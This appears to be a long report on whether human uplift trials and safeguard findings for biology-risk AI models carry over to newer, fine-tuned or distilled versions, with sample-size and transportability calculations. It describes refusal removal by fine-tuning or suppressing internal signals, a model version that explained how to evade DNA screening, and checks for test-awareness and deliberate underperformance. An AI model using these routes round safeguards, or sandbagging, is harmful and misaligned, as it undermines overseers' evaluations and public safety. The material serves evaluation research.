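To turn this into an estimate for a newer model, an evaluator can keep one part of the old result and replace another. In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is legitimate. They define transportability as a "license to transfer" causal effects from an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe. Their method starts with a causal diagram, on which the researcher marks every mechanism that might differ between the old and new settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is a claim that it works the same way in both.

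Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the case that applies here, in which something measurable lies between the treatment and the outcome. Their example is a biological marker that a treatment changes and that in turn affects a disease. If the two populations differ only in how the marker responds to the treatment, then

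$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\;P^*(z\mid x)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that experimenters assign the treatment, $z$ is the marker, $y$ is the outcome, and an asterisk marks the new setting. The researcher weights the old experiment's success rate at each value of the marker by how common that value is in the new setting.

In the cloning task, $x$ is access to a model, $z$ is whether the person has a workable plan, and $y$ is success. The old trial supplies the success rate of people who had a workable plan, and the new model supplies the share of people who would have one. Call that share $g$, among the 60 people who requested materials. Nobody succeeds with an unworkable plan, so the expected number of successes is

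$$60\times\left[\,g\times\frac{12}{29}+(1-g)\times 0\,\right]$$

With the old models, $g$ was 29/60, which gives back the 12 successes of the trial. If a new model had advised all 60 correctly and they had followed the advice, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded. The internet group's 14 successes out of 76 stay as they were, so the uplift ratio changes too:

| Share with a workable plan | Expected successes out of 77 | Uplift ratio for cloning |
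|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the trial) | 12 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 17 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 22 | 1.58 |
| 100% | 25 | 1.75 |

Better advice on two computer steps could therefore turn an apparent slight hindrance into substantial uplift. The last ratio is based on 12 successes among 29 people and 14 among 76, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.9 to 3.4. The upper end exceeds 2.5, the level of concern in the invented example, so an evaluator using that level could no longer treat the cloning result as reassuring.

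The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning did so. If that proportion held among 25 people who succeeded at cloning, about 8 would have completed all three, or 11% of the whole group instead of 5%. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey had expected 7% for a repeat with 2026 models. But a proportion based on 12 people is very imprecise, and a newer model would probably also change how people did on the other tasks.

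### Were the misled participants as able as the rest?

The figure of 25 assumes that the 31 people with unworkable plans would have done as well in the laboratory as the 29 with workable ones. This may not be true, because people who wrote clear questions, gave the model the full sequences and checked its answers were more likely to get good advice, and may also have been more careful there.

Bareinboim and Pearl describe a similar problem. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles records how well a treatment works at each level of language skill, but the effect depends on age, which nobody measured. New Yorkers are older, so a New Yorker with a given level of skill is probably older than someone in Los Angeles with the same level, and will respond differently. In the cloning task, a workable plan is like language skill. Having one partly indicates an able participant when the model is poor,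 but nearly everyone has one when the model is good, so the people with workable plans are then less able on average and their success rate should be lower than 41%.

The trial gives some idea of the size of this effect. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Suppose the misled participants scored a full standard deviation lower than the others, which would be a large gap, and reasoning mattered as much for cloning as for cell culture. Then 27% of them would have succeeded with good advice, and the total would be about 20 instead of 25. If they had been only half as successful as the others, the total would be about 18. In the extreme case where none of them could have done the bench work, the total would stay at 12.

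Coding people by their last attempt may also make 41% too high. Someone who started with the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as misled, even though the bench work had stopped them first. Anyone who succeeded had no reason to switch. But 41% could also be too low, because good advice on the first day would have given people who spent weeks on a hopeless plan more time to practice and make further attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues were appropriately cautious in writing that the success rate "could be as high as 41%".

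The formula also leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials. A more helpful model might have led some of them to start. If all 77 people had begun lab work with a workable plan, a 41% success rate would mean 32 successes.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Stating the assumption openly shows what a follow-up should measure. Evaluators could compare the misled and well-advised participants on tasks where both got good advice. They could also give a new group of novices a correct plan and see how many succeed in the lab.

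### Replaying old questions

The other part of the formula requires knowing how often the new model would give people a workable plan. The cheapest way to estimate this is replay, which means sending the participants' recorded questions to the new model and grading its answers. Replay uses the words of real novices, including their omissions and misunderstandings, whereas benchmark questions usually come from experts who use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts. The task of picking DNA pieces has a known correct answer, so a program could grade thousands of replies.

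Replaying recorded questions to a new model works well for the opening question, but later questions depend on the old model's answers. Suppose a participant asked which pieces to use, got a wrong answer, and then asked how to join those pieces. A new model that answered the first question correctly would never have received the second one. The evaluator can't tell what the participant would have asked instead, or whether they would have believed the new answer.

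Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of the help came in long exchanges. If each answer from a new model has a 10% chance of being different enough to change the participant's next question, a replay of the recorded prompts matches what would have happened only 35% of the time after ten answers and 9% of the time after 23. Conversations with a better model would diverge from the recorded ones sooner.

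An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by replaying one answer at a time. The evaluator gives the new model the old conversation up to some point and grades only its next reply. This tests whether the new model would correct an earlier mistake. But the old model's errors may also lead the new model to make errors it wouldn't have made if it had handled the whole conversation. The score therefore measures how well the new model takes over from the old one, which may be better or worse than how well it would have guided the person from the start.

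### Simulated users

A language model playing a novice could react to new answers, so the conversation would not have to follow the old record. Researchers already test AI agents with simulated users, usually on tasks such as customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users in interactive settings as scarce. Two 2026 papers have since made such comparisons, and both found systematic differences.

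*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real people. Tests with simulated users underestimated how often real people succeeded on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

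Some of these differences would probably raise uplift estimates, and others would probably lower them. A simulated novice who gives the model all the sequences at once will get better advice than many real novices did. One who never objects to a wrong answer will miss chances to correct it. A simulator also has to pretend not to know biology that it does know, and some of this knowledge may affect its questions. Nobody can correct for the net error without data from people. Some of the research on this problem also relies heavily on models. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), language models played the users and labeled their reactions, and Claude coded the text checks with no human coders.

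An evaluator can use an old trial to check a simulator before relying on it. The evaluator has simulated novices work with the reference model and counts how many end up with a workable plan. In the cloning task, the count should be close to the trial's 29 out of 60, and the failures should be of the same kinds. If the count is 55, the simulated novices are too easy to help. A simulator that passes is more credible with a successor, though it may still fail there because people might trust or question a better model differently. Simulated users can't grow cells, so they can only provide an estimate of the share of people with a workable plan, and the success rate at the bench has to be measured with people.

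### A bridging study with people

A bridging study avoids most of these problems because novices react to the new model as they use it. It can be smaller than the original study if it only has to show that the successor stays within a margin of the reference model. Regulators similarly ask for a small study when an existing medicine is to be used in a new population. The simplest design randomly assigns novices to one of the two models and compares their success rates.

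Write $p_R$ and $p_S$ for the true success rates with the reference model and the successor, and $m$ for the margin. The number of people needed in each arm (each group of the trial) is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_R(1-p_R)+p_S(1-p_S)\big]}{\big[m-(p_S-p_R)\big]^2}$$

The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a successor to 5% when its true difference from the earlier model equals the margin. The value 0.842 gives a successor an 80% chance of passing if the true rates match those in the formula. If 30% of people succeed with either model, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 260 people per arm. A margin of 20 points requires about 65, because doubling the margin divides the number by four.

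Those figures are for a successor that is no better than the reference model. If it is somewhat better, but still within the margin, the study has to be larger:

| True success rate with the successor | People per arm, margin of 10 points | People per arm, margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 260 | 65 |
| 35% | 1,082 | 121 |
| 40% | Can't pass reliably at any size | 279 |

Most successors are better than their predecessors, so a developer that plans for 65 people per arm will often get an inconclusive result. A trial the size of Active Site's could check the wider margin only if the models were nearly equal.

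The wider margin may also be too wide to rule out a concerning result. If 30% of people in the invented example succeeded with the reference model, a 10-point rise would increase the uplift ratio from 1.8 to 2.4, just below the level of concern, but a 20-point rise would increase it to 3.0, which is above that level. The new model in that example would therefore need the more expensive study.

#### Keeping the reference model in the trial

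If a developer saves money by testing people only with the successor and comparing them with the original study's participants, any change in users, staff or scoring since then would look like a difference between the models. If people use both models in the same weeks and laboratory, such changes affect both arms. A third arm, in which people use only the internet, would also show whether the task can detect uplift.

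A new trial of the successor against the internet alone doesn't solve the problem either. It measures the successor's uplift, but the developer then has to subtract the uplift measured in the original study, which adds that study's uncertainty to the result. Suppose that 30% of people succeed in every group and that the original study was as large as Active Site's. However many people the new trial recruits, the uncertainty in the old data would prevent the developer from having the same 80% chance of confirming a margin smaller than about 18 points. If the new trial includes the reference model, 260 people per arm are enough for a margin of 10 points.

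This design requires the developer to keep the reference model available and unchanged. One remedy that Paskov and colleagues collected from their interviews is "versioned snapshots", which let a research team return to the exact model it tested earlier. To update Active Site's trial, evaluators would have to include models from all three companies in the reference arm, or choose one and accept a looser link to the original result.

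#### Counting steps instead of finishers

A trial in which almost nobody finishes provides little evidence about how two models compare. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, success rates for single tasks and the steps within them were closer to 50%, so differences were easier to detect.

When the margin is a ratio, the sample size needed depends heavily on the success rate with the reference model. In the invented example, the margin allows the successor to raise the success rate by a factor of at most 2.5/1.8, or about 1.39. To rule out a larger rise, a bridging study would need about 2,200 people per arm if 5% succeed with the reference model, 270 if 30% do and 115 if half do.

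Evaluators can gain more by recording how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided cloning into seven steps, from starting the task to producing two perfect products. If $q_i$ is the share of people whose furthest step is $i$, the number of people needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i q_i^3}$$

When evaluators record only whether people finished, and 5% did, the denominator in the sample-size formula is 0.14. If they instead record which of five steps each person reached, and people are spread evenly across those steps, the denominator is 0.96 and the study needs about one-seventh as many participants.

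This calculation assumes that a better model improves the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. Active Site's trial casts doubt on this assumption, because people with models were ahead at every step of cloning except the last. Two models could look equivalent on the early steps even if one is much better at helping people complete the last step, which matters most for safety. A bridging study should therefore set a margin for the late steps as well as for overall progress.

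It should also define steps by what people do. In the original coding, 56 people passed the step "Requested the correct materials", but only 33 used the right pieces. A successor that helped people choose among the pieces they had requested might have scored no better on that step.

With step results, evaluators can also test people on only part of the task. To compare two models on cloning, they could ask novices to plan the work at a computer and score the plans, then use the old trial's 41% to estimate success at the bench. If about half of people produce a workable plan, 78 people per arm would be enough to check a margin of 20 points at this step. The transport formula converts that margin to about 6.5 points in final success. A full laboratory study would need about 390 people per arm to check a margin that small. The estimate is reliable only if the 41% holds for the new group, so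 it would be sensible to send a random sample of the planners on to the laboratory to check this.

### Trials twice a year

A bridging study for every release would still be too slow for most release schedules. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes a separate series of thorough trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Companies would keep testing each new model with benchmarks. Each trial would test several models together and check whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do.

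This would give the regression on benchmark scores the data it lacks. If each trial covered three models, two trials a year would produce ten data points in less than two years, and ten points were enough for a usable slope in the earlier calculation. But each added model needs its own participants, so the trials would have to be much larger than Active Site's to measure each model equally well.

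The first human evidence could still come about 14 months after a model's release. If the model came out just after one trial began, the next might not start for six months. That trial could then take eight weeks, and its results could take another six months to appear, as Active Site's did. Righetti thinks experienced teams can work faster, and a company could get preliminary results much sooner than the public.

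For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting new participants and gives them new models as they come out. Medical researchers run similar studies, called platform trials, in which they add and drop treatments during the trial. For a fair comparison, the analysis should use only people who started in the same period. If such a trial recruited ten people a week and divided them equally between the reference model and a successor, it would have 65 in each arm after 13 weeks but would need a year to reach 260. It could therefore detect a large increase in uplift fairly soon, but a comparison with a 10-point margin would take so long that several new models would be released before it finished.

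Righetti's proposal depends on release decisions being meaningfully reversible. If a company controls access to its model and a later trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He rules out the approach for releases that nobody can undo, for dangers too severe to accept even between trials, and for cases where the next trial is too far away. The safeguards must also be ready by the time a trial shows they are needed. Righetti estimates that recent filters for weapons-related content took teams of engineers months to develop, and advises companies to build and test such filters in advance.

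## When does a result carry over to a point release?

If human trials run only twice a year, developers will release several models between trials, and each time someone will have to decide whether the last result still applies. A finding about ability applies to a point release that has the same weights, tools and settings as the reference model. If the weights have changed, someone has to compare the two models on the relevant tasks. Safeguards need new tests for every release, and sometimes between releases, because a developer can change them at any time.

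### What changes between versions

The answer a user gets depends on the model's weights and on everything the developer has built around them. Any of these can change between adjacent version numbers:

| What changes | Could it alter uplift? |
|---|---|
| Base model (the first and largest stage of training) | Yes, probably more than anything else, because most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage |
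| Later training | Yes, since it affects how well the model explains, plans and corrects users, as well as what it refuses |
| Tools, such as search or running programs | Yes, especially if the model can now do steps that users had to do themselves |
| Thinking time | Yes on hard problems, but little on simple questions |
| Context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Yes in projects that last for weeks, but little in short exchanges |
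| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Usually only slightly, though it can change refusals and the amount of detail |
| Safeguards | Yes for ordinary users, though the underlying ability stays the same |

Changes outside the weights can have large effects. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on speeding up low-level code, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the program that gives a model its task and runs its tools) as with the standard one. On one hacking test, a lower score came from a quirk that affected the model only in shorter contexts. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a section to the model's safety report on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that keeps working between conversations might help a novice more than a chatbot does, and a trial of the chatbot wouldn't measure that extra help.

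A tester can learn little from a version number about which of these things has changed. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna share a number, but Sol and Luna are separate, cheaper models trained with similar methods, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. Both kept their names after an October update, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes. A year earlier, the company had updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. GPT-5.2 got a new number but kept largely the same safety measures as earlier GPT-5 models, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

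Version steps of the same size aren't comparable either. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in abilities relevant to biological risk, but thought that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. A step of 0.2 was therefore enough to cross one of OpenAI's main safety thresholds.

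Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that OpenAI attaches to some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, four of them dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code made up more than 18.8% of any name's total. A new code may reflect only different hardware or serving software, so these results don't show that the models' abilities kept changing. But OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code means, so outsiders can't use it to confirm that they are testing the same system as before.

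### From the tested snapshot to the released model

Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and a human trial may have to start before the final one exists. Even applying the result to the finished model then involves a small assumption, that the earlier snapshot was similar enough. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos 5 for its expert testing and uplift trials. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the snapshot and three had only the internet. In another, five teams of three used it to plan a biological attack. Anthropic wrote that it "did not directly compare performance" between this snapshot and the final model, but expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

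That expectation is reasonable, because the two versions presumably share a base model and much of their later training. But Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6, as with earlier Claude 4 models, that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy tests. On two of the weapons-related tasks, some later snapshots of Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier ones, and Anthropic did not clearly understand why. Anthropic counts the best score of any snapshot, but this works only for automated tests, because a human trial uses just one snapshot.

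It's unclear whether the snapshot or the final version of Mythos 5 would have helped people more. The snapshot had less training, which might have made it weaker, but it also lacked refusal training, which might have made it more useful. Even so, Anthropic noticed that the snapshot considered refusing or holding back on a small share of dangerous biology tasks. The difference between versions matters more for Mythos 5 than for most models because Anthropic placed it near the CB-2 threshold, so even a modest gain between the snapshot and the final version could have changed the verdict.

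Anthropic could have put a limit on that gain by running the snapshot on the same two automated tests as the final model. The tests involved designing RNA sequences and predicting which virus shells would assemble, and neither tended to provoke refusals. Each model made eight attempts under each set of conditions. With that many attempts per version, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the gain would be about 0.9 standard deviations above the measured difference, where the standard deviation is the variation between attempts by one model. With 32 attempts per version, it would be about 0.4.

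Those tests cover only part of what the trial participants did. Anthropic could also have given a helpful-only version of the final model questions that participants had asked the snapshot, and had experts compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Neither comparison would measure uplift, but together they would provide evidence about the advice people received, where there is now only an expectation.

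Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two parts. The first is that testers examined a system and found a certain property. The second is that later users are dealing with the same system. Supporting the second part requires a precise record of what the testers used. Anthropic's report is unclear about which model was used in the crop disease exercise, where biologists without specialist knowledge outperformed specialists. According to one passage, the exercise used the final model, but according to another, participants in the human tests generally used the earlier snapshot.

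### Why safeguard results carry over worst

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a finding about what one can do applies to the other. But Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and hacking, and lets only vetted partners use Mythos 5. A study of ordinary Fable 5 users would therefore be weak evidence of what a Mythos 5 user could do.

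A trial of Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps might not measure Fable 5, because the latest Claude Opus model answers instead when a classifier is triggered. That was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Opus 5 followed in July. If Anthropic kept the same rule, Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5 would have answered participants' most sensitive questions in a trial that ran through the summer, while the name on the screen stayed the same. Anthropic also revised another of Fable 5's safeguards, for requests about building advanced AI models, within two days of publishing the model's safety report.

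OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much refusal rates can change while ability stays much the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test checks whether a model will help get dangerous DNA past DNA suppliers' screening. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request because of their own training. The first GPT-6.2 Astra version refused 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to evade the screening, and a user could apply that explanation to the original sequence.

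SecureBio reported this on October 30. On November 6, OpenAI supplied new versions, including one that refused every request with the classifiers off, and the public release followed on November 17. Versions with the full safeguards had refused everything throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked even with the first version. The gap would have mattered for someone who had got around the classifiers, or for trusted customers for whom OpenAI had switched them off. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reported that both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adjusted which requests the models refuse.

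Safeguards keep changing after release, and a benchmark called BioTIER makes some of these changes visible. It consists of 542 prompts written by 15 experts with PhDs. Marshall and colleagues classify 398 as hazardous enough that a model should refuse them for general users, and 144 as harmless or borderline questions that it should answer. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the same models gave different results on different dates:

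| Model | Measure | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

Opus 5.5's shift took place between October 29 and November 5, 2026, and Grok 4.7's over about a month. Both shifts are more than three times their standard errors, even if the two runs are treated as independent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. SecureBio traced them to blocks imposed outside the model. Gemini's refusals also changed in type, from evasive answers by the model to blocks by a classifier, which suggests a new or stricter filter.

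The change in Grok looks larger to an attacker, because the share of hazardous prompts that got through rose from 11.5% to about 20%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten rewordings of a request would get at least one through 71% of the time at the old rate and 89% at the new one. Real filters tend to block whole topics, so the true figures are probably lower.

A refusal rate measured before launch may be wrong within weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% for high-risk prompts, which applies only to the configuration SecureBio tested. In a human study with the safeguards on, researchers could run BioTIER every week during the trial. If the refusal rate changed, they would know that participants before and after the change had faced different obstacles.

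### Is it the same model?

A research team that relies on someone else's model needs to know whether it has changed. Several statistical tests can check this by comparing answers. In a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, a tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service in question. Write $x$ and $x'$ for two answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ for two from the trusted copy, and $k$ for a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. The test is based on

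$$D=\text{average } k(x,x')+\text{average } k(y,y')-2\times\text{average } k(x,y)$$

If both sources produce the same range of answers, an answer from one is as similar to the other's answers as to other answers from its own source, and $D$ is close to zero. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes Gao and colleagues tried. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

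*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester collects many answers to each prompt from the trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end reveal a difference. The method is meant to work with prompts that look ordinary, because a dishonest company could recognize unusual test prompts and send them to the original model.

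Other methods are much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the services it checked on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. This makes the method about 30 times cheaper than alternatives.

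These tests are useful for confirming that a model stays the same during a trial, or that the released model is the one outside testers examined. They are much less useful for comparing a point release with its predecessor. The two models will almost certainly differ, and a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will find differences far too small to affect a novice in a laboratory. A finding of no difference also doesn't prove equivalence, because these are ordinary significance tests.

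Whether a test detects a difference between two models also depends on its prompts. Everyday questions rarely trigger Fable 5's extra classifiers, so a tester would discover the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only by asking about the restricted subjects.

A developer could show more firmly whether a model has changed by running it on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would reveal any change to the signed weights or settings, but it requires the developer's cooperation and equipment that AI companies don't yet have on a commercial scale.

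### How much has it changed?

For a point release with new weights, the size and location of the changes matter more than their existence. A total score can hide both, because a successor may gain on some questions and lose on others. Suppose each model answers the same $n$ questions once. Let $b$ be the number that only the successor gets right and $c$ the number that only the reference model gets right. The rise in score and its standard error are

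$$\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In both of these invented comparisons, the two models score 60%:

| | Few answers change | Many answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Only the reference model is right | 4 | 30 |
| Only the successor is right | 4 | 30 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 4% | 30% |
| Upper limit for the rise in score (one-sided 95%) | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |

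If the developer had tested each model on a different set of 200 questions, the upper limit would be 8.1 points. Using the same questions for both models therefore makes the comparison more precise, especially if their results mostly match.

Some answers would change even if the successor were an exact copy, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, two runs will produce one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time. A developer therefore also has to run the reference model twice, measure how often its results differ between runs, and attribute only the differences beyond that rate to the new version.

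If a successor's total score is the same but many of its answers have changed, the score is weaker evidence that uplift is the same, though the changes don't prove that uplift differs. In Active Site's cloning task, for example, a successor that had improved only at choosing DNA pieces could have helped many more people succeed, even if lower scores elsewhere kept its total the same.

A point release can improve on some dangerous tasks and get worse on others. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on practical virology questions, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialized biology. Its version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the DNA screening task, against 72.8% for the older model. Averaging these results would suggest little change, but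 a developer assessing an attack that depends on virology should look at the three-point rise. For a laboratory task like cloning, the molecular biology score is probably more relevant.

SecureBio left refused questions out of its knowledge scores. That is sensible for measuring ability, but if two models refuse different questions, their scores are based on different sets of questions. A matched comparison should use only the questions that both models answered, or test versions of the models without safeguards. It should also repeat the few questions on which a project might depend. If both models get such a question right about half the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 22 percentage points with 10 attempts each, and 7 with 100 attempts each.

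A matched comparison is most informative if the successor is no better at any of the steps that stopped people in the original study. Better advice on other steps is then unlikely to raise uplift, and evaluators don't need to know how much human performance rises with model scores. If the successor has improved at one of the steps that stopped people, the comparison shows where it improved, but not how many more people would finish.

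Developers can also compare the two models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Anthropic used one to compare several checkpoints (snapshots from training) of Opus 4.6, and inspected the features whose activity had risen or fallen most. Features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active in honesty tests, and features related to AI in science fiction had become less active in tests of misbehavior. Anthropic saw nothing especially worrying, but it inspected only the largest changes, and a small change might be enough to fix one critical piece of advice.

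Comparing two models' internal features can't yet put a limit on uplift. If a feature for virology were more active in the newer model, we still wouldn't know whether the model's advice had improved. Comparing two releases is also harder than comparing checkpoints from one training run, because separately trained models may represent the same idea differently.

Comparing features can still reveal that two scores don't mean the same thing. The same analysis showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested increased dramatically during training. If a successor recognizes tests more often than the reference model does, an equal score is weaker evidence of equal ability. To check whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming on questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals linked to being tested and to refusing. The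 scores barely changed. A developer could run the same check on the reference model and its successor before treating their scores as comparable.

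## When does a result carry over to a fine-tuned or distilled model?

A developer preparing a point release usually has the old model, its test scores and a record of what changed, but someone who fine-tunes or distills another company's model may have none of these. For a fine-tuned variant, a finding about ability generally holds unless the extra training added something relevant to the task, but a few minutes of training can invalidate a finding about safeguards. A distilled model is harder to judge by its origins because it learns some of its abilities from a teacher, the model whose outputs it is trained on, and has others from its own earlier training.

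### Removing refusals

Developers teach a language model to refuse only after the first stage of training, and this later training uses much less data and leaves the model's knowledge in place. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing, with little loss of their other abilities. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

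Fine-tuning on ten examples can't teach a model virology, so a variant that has only lost its refusals is about as able as the original. A human study of a helpful-only version therefore applies almost directly to the variant. A study of the ordinary version may not apply, because the variant will answer questions that the participants' model declined. Active Site's trial falls between these cases, since its models ran without classifiers but kept their refusal training.

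Fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model only if the training data contain it. Fine-tuning on specialist material may make a model much better at one subject without affecting its other abilities, and its general score will hardly change.

### What OpenAI tested again for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are built for drug discovery and other life science research, and only organizations that OpenAI has vetted can use them. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life science data. OpenAI considered the two models comparable outside biology. On Labwork Bench, an unpublished test of how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the results, the new model scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. If this were the only score to change in a 20-test average, the average would rise by 0.37 points, which few people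 would notice.

OpenAI lists Labwork Bench, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory work, among the model's beneficial capabilities, separately from the tests it used to judge danger. But the novices in Active Site's trial needed help with the same kind of troubleshooting. Anyone deciding whether an old uplift result applies to this model should therefore look at the beneficial tests too.

OpenAI gathered new evidence on some dangers and reused GPT-5.5's results for others:

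| Subject | Evidence for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Six automated tests |
| Hacking | Ability "at or below the level of GPT-5.5" |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-5.5's verdict, because the added data were unrelated |
| Human uplift | No study reported |

The argument about self-improvement is good because OpenAI knew what it had added and why it shouldn't matter. A few automated tests would have strengthened the argument with little effort. In biology, OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 as High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and it applied the same rating to the new model. That rating was easy to justify, since a finding of danger carries over readily. The six tests mattered more for concluding that the model was still below the next level, Critical.

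The model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test except one about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, and it did worse on tests of those subjects than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro could therefore serve as an upper bound for virology, but we can infer little from that about laboratory work in general, where the extra training clearly helped.

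Findings about GPT-5.5's safeguards don't apply to the Rosalind model. OpenAI trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious ones. OpenAI also didn't use automated filters to block its answers in real time. The main safeguard is customer vetting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, eligible organizations will keep getting new Rosalind models as they come out. A customer approved for one model can later get a more capable one, so the vetting has to be strict enough for future models.

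The next report, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), came on October 30. It lists eight biological and chemical tests and has sections on hacking and AI self-improvement, but it lists no human study among its safety evaluations. Four of the eight tests also appear in the June report. OpenAI dropped that report's other two tests and added four, mostly about predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Replacing easy tests is sensible, but to compare the two models on the new tests, OpenAI would have to run them on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as well.

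### Testing the worst plausible variant

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so no developer can test every variant. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to create the most dangerous variant itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

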